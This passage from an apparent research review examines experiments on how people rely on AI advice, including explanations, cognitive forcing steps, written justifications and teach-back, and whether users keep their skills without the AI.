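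Each participant worked under two of three conditions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and their rationales. They screened between 5 and 15 submissions under each condition, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per submission. Altogether they made 3,002 decisions.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
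| Passed the submission | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreed with the AI, all cases | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when it recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejecting on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejecting on judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

People who never saw the AI's recommendations still agreed with them 54% of the time, which is the baseline for judging the AI's influence. The technology consultancy Okoone reports that evaluators accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time, but this average includes decisions people made without seeing the recommendations.

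Most of the AI's influence came from the recommendation itself. The rationales made little difference when the AI recommended passing a submission or rejecting it on factual criteria, but they raised agreement by about 12 points when it recommended rejecting a submission on judgement. This fits the idea that people's use of explanations depends on how hard the recommendation is to check. A screener can look up whether a prototype exists, but she has no quick way to check a claim that a proposal isn't worth a reviewer's time, so she may accept a fluent argument for it.

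The countdown may have strengthened this effect. Most people can't read five 200-word rationales in two and a half minutes, even without opening the application, so screeners who read them had less time to form their own view. Decisions took about as long under all three conditions, so the rationales did not lead people to spend extra time checking. With more time, screeners might have checked more, or just read more.

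Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks as a measure of engagement. Among people who saw rationales, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI when it rejected a submission on factual criteria. They may have been looking for evidence and found that the AI was wrong. But nobody was assigned to engage more, so they may equally have disagreed from the start and clicked to find support.

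### Whether the rationales made decisions worse

Because an innovation competition has no correct answers, the researchers used ratings from MIT Solve judges, who scored the same submissions separately, in the early version of the paper. In every condition, screeners passed submissions with higher average ratings than those they rejected. The gap in innovativeness was 0.15 points without AI, 0.37 with recommendations alone and 0.31 with rationales. For feasibility, the gaps were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44. Screeners with AI selected better-rated ideas than screeners without it. The researchers conclude that recommendations alone worked best, but the differences between the two AI conditions are small compared with their margins of error.

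A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), again reports that both AI conditions outperformed people working alone and that recommendations with rationales did no better than recommendations without them. It also raises the concern that rationales may have led people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential, but does not present this as an established result.

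The most recent version is less favourable to rationales. Wright quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decision quality while rationales did not, even though people complied with them more. According to Okoone, this version compared screeners' decisions with those of a panel of four human experts. Screeners with rationales passed fewer submissions that the panel would have rejected, but they rejected more that the panel would have passed. Wrongful rejections reportedly rose "substantially", but neither summary gives the rates.

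Some of that increase would have happened even if the rationales had not impaired people's judgement. The pass rate fell from 62% to 57% when rationales were added, and a lower pass rate by itself tends to produce more wrongful rejections and fewer wrongful passes. The AI was also instructed to pass only what clearly met the criterion, so rationales that made people follow it would make them stricter too.

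But the researchers also found that rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. They attribute this to people relying on persuasive text instead of checking independently. If they are right, the rationales weakened the independent checking that human screeners are there to provide. The evidence more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that, in all three versions, adding a rationale made people agree more with the AI but did not improve their selections compared with showing the recommendation alone.

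The harm from the extra wrongful rejections depends on the stage of the competition. If a weak idea passes the first screen, a reviewer spends some time on it but can still reject it, whereas a good idea that fails is eliminated. The opposite might hold in fraud detection, where an organisation may prefer to investigate too many cases rather than too few. Okoone notes that the researchers think explanations could suit such work better.

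### Whether expertise protected the experts

Lane and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced experts and non-experts to a similar degree, but their more detailed results are less uniform. When the AI recommended rejecting a submission on judgement, the recommendation alone raised rejections by about 12 points among experts and 23 among non-experts. Adding a rationale brought the increases to about 27 and 34 points. Experts seem to have resisted the bare recommendation better, but adding the rationale swayed them at least as much as it swayed non-experts, by about 14 points compared with 11. None of these differences between the groups was statistically significant, and 72 experts are too few to rule out a moderate difference either way.

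The clearest difference between experts and non-experts appeared when the AI recommended passing a submission. Recommendations with rationales raised the pass rate by about 16 points among non-experts and by only 3 among experts. Experts were already passing more of these submissions without AI, which left less room for an increase, so the smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that they considered the rationales and were unpersuaded.

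The researchers also defined "expert" loosely, by affiliation with MIT Solve rather than by how well people judged submissions, and some affiliates may have done little screening. The physicians in the skin study had training that helped them judge whether an explanation was medically plausible, which could be why they resisted poor explanations while the MIT Solve experts gave way to arguments about quality. The hospital clinicians had relevant training too, but the heat maps they saw contained no argument to check. On this reading, expertise protects people when it gives them specific knowledge to compare with the machine's reasons, and seniority or familiarity with an organisation is not enough. No experiment has tested this directly, and the three studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

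### Advice on a hospital rota

Explanations can also have little effect on professionals' decisions. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a prototype for planning nurses' shifts and tested it with nurses and shift planners. The system forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. It then suggests changes to the rota, such as giving a nurse a day off when the early shift will have too many staff. Planners can accept or decline each suggestion.

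The system's explanations are short and faithful. A fixed procedure gives the rota penalty points for staffing problems and breaches of working-time rules, and looks for single changes that reduce the total. The explanation names the penalty that the change reduces most, for instance "reduction of overstaffing". Participants generally liked the explanations, but they had no significant effect on how much advice participants accepted or how confident participants were in their decisions.

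One possible reason is that experienced planners already knew the information in the explanation. The screen showed the number of nurses on each shift, so a planner could already see the overstaffing. She might have wanted to know why the system had picked this nurse and not a colleague who had asked for the day off, which a penalty for overstaffing can't explain. However, Rollwagen and colleagues measured acceptance, and a planner can accept the same number of suggestions while choosing better ones, so their result doesn't show that explanations had no effect on the quality of the rota.

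The prototype also showed the uncertainty of each forecast as a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value 95 times out of 100. Participants frequently misread these ranges, which made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence would be appropriate if a planner understood that a forecast was uncertain, but not if she had misread the chart. The way uncertainty is presented may matter. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people relied on the system more appropriately when it showed its uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 similar cases".

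The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and said their thoughts aloud as they worked. This helped the researchers see how people used the system, but it may have made the participants more careful than they would be on a busy ward. Shia and colleagues studied a different scheduling system that 156 nurses were using at work, and found that those who engaged more with its explanations were more satisfied. However, satisfied users may be more willing to read explanations in the first place.

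### What changes after the session ends

All of these experiments depend on expertise participants already had. Someone who had learned to read skin lesions before using AI could compare an explanation with what she knew. The experiments can't show whether she could still do this after two years of reading explanations, or whether a trainee who had always had explanations would learn to. The colonoscopy study did follow doctors for months, but its software gave no reasons.

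The MIT Solve screeners spent up to 90 minutes on the task, and their behaviour changed in that time. Under their second condition, they decided about 25 seconds faster per submission than under their first, and their pass rate was about five percentage points lower. Practice, fatigue or boredom could each explain this. If behaviour shifts this much within one session, it may be quite different after a year, when people may no longer read explanations that they read carefully on the first day.

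The hospital clinicians also saw an unusual mix of cases. Half of the AI predictions came from biased models, because researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond. Software used in a hospital would hopefully be biased less often. When errors are rare, clinicians have fewer chances to learn what a bad explanation looks like and less reason to expect one. In the experiment, clinicians also could not examine the patient or order another test, as doctors often would if they doubted the software. The experiments may therefore overstate some errors and understate others.

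None of these experiments compared professionals who had to give reasons with professionals who did not. The MIT Solve screeners had to select the criterion that a rejected submission failed, but they did so under all three conditions. Lane and colleagues interviewed 11 of the MIT Solve staff afterwards, and several suggested changing the interface so that they could form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

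## Experiments that make people think before accepting advice

The MIT Solve staff who wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's were asking for a kind of cognitive forcing. A forcing step may hide the advice until the user has answered, make her wait for it, or take her through a checklist. It tries to make it harder for her to avoid thinking about the advice, whereas an explanation leaves that choice to her. Experiments on these steps have mostly measured how often people accepted wrong advice and how accurate they were with the AI's help. None of the experiments described here tested whether the steps improved people's later performance without the AI.

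### From medical diagnosis to AI advice

The idea comes from research on doctors' mistakes. An experienced doctor who recognises a pattern usually reaches the right diagnosis quickly, but may stop looking before noticing a detail that doesn't fit. On this view, many diagnostic errors come from hasty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. In 2003 Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, proposed cognitive forcing strategies to interrupt such reasoning. A doctor might have to pause, complete a checklist or rule out another diagnosis before going on.

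A forcing step doesn't have to ask for reasons. A physician who must label a polyp before seeing the software's label can click "harmless" without saying why. If she instead writes a reason after seeing the label, she may never have thought about the polyp independently. Some researchers count written justification as a forcing step, because having to write a reason can make her stop and think. But the two requirements can fail in different ways, because she can guess the label or give a stock phrase as her reason.

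The medical evidence is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which steps that forced doctors to think improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias did. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, found no benefit from such a step in a randomised trial without AI. Their 76 participants, mostly doctors, worked through ten cases written to provoke biased reasoning. After each case, half of them completed a checklist called SLOW, with questions about whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the control group.

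The checklist didn't reliably slow people down either. Those who used it took 1,472 seconds on average and the others took 1,359, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through it. Yet doctors who used the same checklist in separate interviews felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. About three quarters of the people who started the online trial didn't give a usable set of answers, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

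### Choosing ingredients for a meal

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate on the plate and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. A careful user could therefore notice that, say, the rice was missing from the list. The experiment had six conditions:

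- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and explanation, shown immediately
- the same, with a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure
- the suggestion and explanation only if the user clicked to see them
- the suggestion and explanation after the user had answered, with a chance to change the answer
- the suggestion and explanation after a 30-second wait, during which the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

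The last three are forcing steps. The researchers analysed data from 199 people recruited online, most of whom tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
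| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On the first choice, forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance. When the researchers counted only people who had followed the AI on both choices, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, not a significant difference. They report overreliance for the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences among them, so we can't tell whether answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

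Even with a forcing step, people were right much less often on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its advice (27% compared with 49%). The forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points on these questions, which made up a quarter of the total. That alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1, so people must have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but it suggests that, as in the earlier 100-case example, people accepted fewer of the AI's errors and rejected more of its good advice.

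### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed everything immediately (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). But they didn't find the task any harder with the forcing designs, and their willingness to use them often was not significantly lower (3.62 compared with 3.78).

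The evidence for this conclusion is mostly correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. Easy interfaces may make people both content and careless, or overreliance may itself lead to good ratings, since people who never notice the AI's errors have little reason to dislike it. Either way, a company that picks the interface users say they prefer could easily end up with the one where they catch the fewest errors.

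The researchers also used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, and split them into a high half and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of people who got both choices right from 2% to 11% in the high half. In the low half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing steps mainly help people who already do well.

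This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. With forcing steps, both halves became much better at picking the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, going from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. The researchers analysed each half separately, and a significant result in one half but not the other doesn't establish that the two differ. Forcing steps also significantly reduced trust in the system and willingness to use it in the high half, which seemed to benefit more, while neither changed much in the low half.

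Later research hasn't settled whether people who enjoy thinking are less likely to overrely on AI. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three steps meant to make people think before accepting advice failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's judgements of the risk of violence in psychiatry. The steps failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking less. But Cau and Spano found that some explanations increased overreliance among people with a high need for cognition, so enjoying thinking doesn't always protect people.

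### Physicians who answered first

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's output is probably the forcing step that hospitals would find easiest to defend, because it guarantees that the physician has looked at the case. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before answering. The others answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer.

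All participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers made its accuracy fall during the experiment. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired the audio with a picture of the heart sound from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

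Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start.

These participants gave up their first answers too readily. Those answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but from the second block onwards participants did worse with the AI's help than they had done alone. A common objection to answering first is that people will instead become attached to their first answer and reject a good correction. That may still be true when the AI is reliable, since confident students in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues often kept their own answer when they disagreed with the AI.

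Given what the participants had been told, it was sensible to defer to the AI. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of the recordings on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 96% of the time, it will be right when she is wrong on 24% of recordings (0.96 × 0.25), and she will be right when it is wrong on 3% (0.75 × 0.04). The AI is therefore right in eight of every nine disagreements, so she should usually defer. But if the AI is right only half the time, she is right in three of every four disagreements and should usually keep her answer. Answering first shows her that she and the AI disagree, but not which of them is more likely to be right.

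She could find out by counting how often she and the AI disagreed, which would be on 27% of recordings if the AI were 96% accurate, 50% if it were right half the time, and 75% if it were always wrong. Most participants didn't notice that the AI was getting worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported it unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the group that answered first, confidence fell even before people saw the AI's answer, although their accuracy hadn't. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

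Real software would seldom fail so quickly or completely, and 24 people per group is a small sample. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which caused the difference between the groups. Still, the experiment casts serious doubt on the claim that a physician who has thought about a case independently will overrule a bad machine. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to monitor the software as well, since they can see patterns across many patients that one busy doctor can't.

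### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

Another way to make people think is to leave them some of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments in which people received an AI's suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network in which each connection had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar.

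Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits poorly with the idea that people need some difficulty before they will think. It fits better with the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since a full explanation probably makes a route easier to check. A partial explanation might give people more practice, because they have to work out the rest themselves, but the researchers measured reliance, not learning.

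Generative AI often produces a long plan and a draft based on it, so there may be no single answer to withhold. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps for this situation with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. The researchers planted a different error in each of three plans (a wrong step, a missing step and irrelevant steps) and carried it over into the matching draft.

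One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, either from a list or in their own words. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

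Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance, and it did produce significantly less overreliance than the what-if exercise. But no exercise differed significantly from clicking "Proceed", so the main comparison doesn't show that any of them helped. People who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than people who did only one, although the combination had no clear advantage in catching errors. This result and the doctors' praise for the SLOW checklist are reasons not to judge a forcing step by how useful people say it is.

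A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, conflicts with the simple averages as reported. Ghosh and colleagues write that the assumptions exercise roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group, but the people who did this exercise had the highest average accuracy. The order of all four groups is reversed from the simple averages, as is the comparison between tasks with and without errors. The researchers may have modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback and mistakenly reported them as the odds of accurate feedback. If so, the adjusted result would be evidence in favour of the assumptions exercise. Until they clarify this, it would be unwise to rely on that result in either direction.

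### Replacing the recommendation

All of these designs still show the machine's answer at some point. Tim Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that this limits cognitive forcing, because the explanation covers only the option the machine selected. He proposes "evaluative AI", which would help people assess their own hypotheses. A physician who suspects that a polyp is harmless could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then for the evidence about a precancerous growth, and decide without ever receiving a recommendation from the software.

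This should keep the physician's attention on the polyp, but it has drawbacks. She has to think of the right diagnosis, or the software has to list the possibilities for her. She also gives up a recommendation that may be better than her own judgement. In experiments that Thao Le, Miller and colleagues reported in 2024, people who received evidence for and against hypotheses decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation, with a small increase in underreliance. This early evidence is encouraging, but it is about assisted decisions, and we can learn little from it about skill.

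Valdemar Danry and colleagues tried a smaller change in 2023 by turning the AI's explanations into questions. Suppose someone argues that a restaurant's food is unsafe because one customer fell ill. Readers given an ordinary explanation would read that a single case doesn't establish this, while those given a question would have to decide for themselves whether the conclusion follows. The 204 participants judged whether arguments about divisive issues were logically valid. They were better at recognising invalid arguments with questions than with explanations.

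The AI in that experiment was always correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether questions reduce overreliance. A question based on a mistaken analysis might lead people to the wrong conclusion just as easily, and they might hold that conclusion more firmly because they believe they reached it themselves.

### Requiring a written reason

Very few experiments seem to have tested written justification by itself. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec say in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) that they know of only one earlier study of such justifications in the teaching of writing. That study combined the justifications with lessons and a log of AI use, so it couldn't isolate their effect.

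Their own experiment comes much closer. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to write four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the last proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. All students saw the eight suggestions at once. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

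| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, a statistically significant difference for each of the four flawed suggestions. They were no less likely to accept sound ones, so the requirement made them better at telling good suggestions from bad. Deciding on each suggestion separately doesn't seem to have been enough on its own. In a third group, which could accept the whole list with one choice, 32% did so, about the same share as accepted all eight suggestions one by one without giving reasons.

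This is the best evidence so far that having users justify their decisions can improve how they rely on AI. In Hoffmann's experiments on judging bugs, by contrast, having to explain some estimates made no measurable difference. Hoffmann's participants explained estimates they had already made, whereas the students gave reasons as part of deciding, which may have given them a chance to reconsider. The tasks were also very different, since Hoffmann's participants had no advice to reject, while four of the eight suggestions in Tao's experiment contained a flaw that a careful reader could find.

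The experiment doesn't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of 297 seconds to decide, and the others took 121. Having to give a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, though Tao and colleagues point out that general suspicion should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions too. They propose a further experiment in which the comparison group writes something equally long that doesn't evaluate the advice.

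The students' reasons were often poor. They most commonly defended a flawed suggestion with a vague phrase such as "worth adding", and some repeated the suggestion's claim that it would improve the flow of the text. Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the false theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them raised no other objection. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned that it might be factually wrong. The requirement therefore led many students to the right decision for reasons that wouldn't help them recognise the next invented reference. The experiment didn't measure whether their revised proposals were better.

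Students who already know the relevant theories are better able to notice a made-up one. If that is generally true, written justification will help knowledgeable people most and may do little for trainees who have nothing to compare the advice with. Tao and colleagues couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous.

The benefit would also be smaller with better AI. If people still accepted sound suggestions as often, the 24-point drop in acceptance of flawed ones would correct 12 decisions in every 100 when half of the suggestions are flawed, but between two and three when one in ten is. Writing eight reasons is a small effort for the first improvement, but an employer might well hesitate to require it for the second.

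The students had to justify rejections as well as acceptances, which may matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. A rule that requires reasons only for overruling the AI adds such effort, so it could increase overreliance even if the reasons people wrote were excellent.

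### When the step becomes routine

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people meet the same step every day, but there are already signs that people find ways around it. Some of Tao's students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, and the SLOW checklist took hardly any extra time. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes that some research has found that forcing steps worsen automation bias, and links this to the alert fatigue of physicians who see too many warnings.

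Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, judged partly by how uncertain the AI is. Users would then have less reason to click through them without thinking. But the step wouldn't appear when the AI was confidently wrong, and users might learn to treat its absence as a sign that they can accept the answer.

People can rely on AI more appropriately without retaining their own skills. Answering first seems the most promising forcing step for preserving skill, because the user does the whole task each time. Clicking to see the advice or waiting 30 seconds for it requires no practice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes some time. Yet in their experiment, the physicians and students who classified every recording themselves followed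 the failing AI more often than those who hadn't. A hospital might therefore have good reason to make its physicians answer first as practice, even if this doesn't help them catch the software's mistakes.

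## Experiments that take the AI away and test what people can still do

A hospital that makes its physicians answer first as practice needs to know whether the practice works. A few experiments have tested this on other tasks by having people work with an AI and then testing them without it. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether explaining helps people keep an ability, but nearly all of the participants were learning something new, and most took the test within minutes of using the AI.

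### Learning tests and retention tests

A learning test measures what people have picked up soon after practice, while a retention test measures how much of it they still have days, weeks or years later. A study method that does better on one test can do worse on the other. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. The students who reread it remembered more than the others after five minutes but less after a week.

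An immediate test may therefore miss a benefit of explaining, because people who explain something often have to recall it first. It may also show a benefit that is gone a week later.

Retention tests are harder to run with experts than with learners, which is probably one reason why there are so many more experiments on learners. Researchers can test someone the afternoon she learns to use a new programming tool and again a month later. With a physician who has judged polyps for ten years, they have to wait long enough for her to lose some of her skill.

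### Programmers who had to explain code before using it

*Mitigating “Epistemic Debt” in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested teach-back with 78 novice programmers, of whom 53 were university students and 25 were recent graduates of coding bootcamps. All knew basic JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, but none had worked professionally with React, a popular tool for building interactive pages. In a two-hour session, each had up to 90 minutes to build a page where students could log in, enrol in courses and see a warning when two classes overlapped.

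Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three conditions. The manual group could read the official React documentation but could not use generative AI. The unrestricted group had an AI assistant, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could write code and insert it when they clicked a button. The teach-back group had the same assistant, but the button stayed locked until the participant had explained how the code worked and how it handled changes to the page's data.

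A second language model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5. An explanation that said only that the code added a button would score 1. A 3 required an account of how the parts of the code worked together, and a 5 also required unusual cases or effects on the wider design. If the score was below 3, the button stayed locked, and the model pointed out what was missing without giving the answer so that the participant could try again. Participants reached this step between six and seven times on average and needed an average of 2.4 attempts each time. In 62% of the rejected attempts, they had repeated the request or the names in the code without explaining why anything happened.

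Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away from everyone and planted a bug in each participant's code. The page was supposed to wait for the database to confirm a student's enrolment in a course, and to undo the change on the screen if saving failed. The bug removed both safeguards, so a course could appear in a student's list and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

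| | Manual | Unrestricted AI | Teach-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the page in automatic checks | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average time spent building | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| Failed to repair it | 30.8% | 76.9% | 38.5% |

Sankaranarayanan reports only one statistical test, covering all three groups together, but the counts allow direct comparisons between pairs of groups. A standard test comparing the unrestricted and teach-back groups gives a *p* of about .01. Because the groups are small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The comparison with the manual group is even less certain, since teach-back could be anywhere from 18 points better than working without AI to 33 points worse.

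The teach-back group took about 16 minutes longer to build the page than the group with unrestricted AI, and 72% of the teach-back group at first found the explanation step annoying or an obstacle. They still finished about 24 minutes sooner than the manual group and built a much better page. If these results held up in daily work, an employer would have good reason to accept the delay.

### Explaining the code that later broke

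The repair test was very close to what the teach-back group had practised. Sankaranarayanan calibrated the marking with sample explanations, including one of how the page waits for the database before updating a student's list and another of how it undoes the change when saving fails. The bug removed both of these safeguards. Participants had therefore probably already explained the mechanism they had to repair, with feedback until they got it right.

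Sankaranarayanan considers this the point of the method because people should recognise damage to code they understand. That is fair, and the result is good evidence that explaining a piece of code helps a beginner maintain it an hour later. It is much weaker evidence that explaining makes someone a better programmer, because testing that would require a bug in code that nobody had explained.

The locked button also combined an explanation, feedback on it, and a delay. Participants in the teach-back group spent an average of 36 minutes reading, writing and explaining code, compared with 18.5 minutes in the unrestricted group. No group spent the extra time reading an explanation by the AI or waiting. In research on self-explanation, the benefit of explaining was only about half as large when the comparison group had a written explanation to read. Part of the benefit here may therefore have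 come from studying the code for longer.

The manual group's failure rate of 31% is a poor standard for what people can do if they learn without AI. Its members had met only 42% of the requirements when their time ran out, and Sankaranarayanan does not say how the bug got into pages that might not have had a working enrolment function. An unfinished page may also contain less code to search.

Some of the reported figures don't fit together either. The automatic score came from 12 checks of equal weight, so it could only rise in steps of 8.33 points. The first version of the paper lists scores of 72, 95, 98, 90 and 82 for five participants, none of which is possible. It also reports that both AI groups completed 100% of the requirements, although their pages averaged 92% and 89% in the checks. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a second way of scoring, but the exact numbers deserve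 some caution until another team repeats the experiment. Sankaranarayanan has published the software and the full procedure, which should make repeating it easier.

A later version of the paper concludes that teach-back reduced "epistemic debt", Sankaranarayanan's term for working software that its owner doesn't understand, from 69.3 to 27.6 points. Each figure matches the average score of a group's pages minus the percentage of people in that group who repaired the bug. Subtracting a measure of people from a measure of pages has no clear meaning, so the repair rates alone are more informative.

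Finally, the model that graded the explanations could accept poor ones. At least one participant seems to have passed with explanations that mostly repeated themselves, and failed to repair the bug. A company that used such a system every day would presumably see more of this, as employees learned which phrases unlocked the button.

### People who chose to ask for explanations

The six people with unrestricted AI who repaired the bug had asked the assistant an average of 4.2 questions about how or why the code worked, while the 20 who failed had asked an average of 0.4. Sankaranarayanan argues that teach-back makes everyone behave like those six. But the six chose to ask their questions, so they may have been more curious or knowledgeable from the start, which would probably have helped them repair the bug whatever they asked.

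*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar pattern. In this Anthropic trial of 52 mostly junior software engineers, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz and the others averaged 67%. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but they were new to Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, then took the 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming but were told to work as quickly as possible.

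Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic suggests that the engineers who worked alone learned this skill by encountering and fixing more errors. If so, requiring engineers to explain AI-written code would not replace that practice, because explaining correct code requires understanding it but not finding out why something fails.

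The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the engineers with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
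| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI. Asking for explanations may not explain this result, because the largest of those groups also wrote its own code and so got practice that the others skipped. The group with the highest score had only two people. The people who relied on the assistant to fix errors asked it plenty of questions and still had the lowest scores, so more conversation with the assistant clearly isn't enough.

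Anthropic says this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect, so Sankaranarayanan overstates it by citing it as direct evidence that how people interact with AI determines what they learn.

*Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) found that neither how often students used AI nor how they used it was systematically related to their results on assessments without AI. The students included a group who used AI heavily but sensibly, mostly to get explanations and find errors and seldom to generate code. Results in a whole course also depend on lectures, exercises and earlier knowledge, which could hide a modest effect of AI use. But if students could protect their skills just by choosing to ask for explanations, one would expect some sign of it in these results.

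### How well people think they understand

People who rely on AI may not notice that they have learned little. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared people's sense of understanding with their marks. The 85 participants, mostly university students, each used one of four chatbots for two tasks. They had six to eight minutes to learn about an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins.

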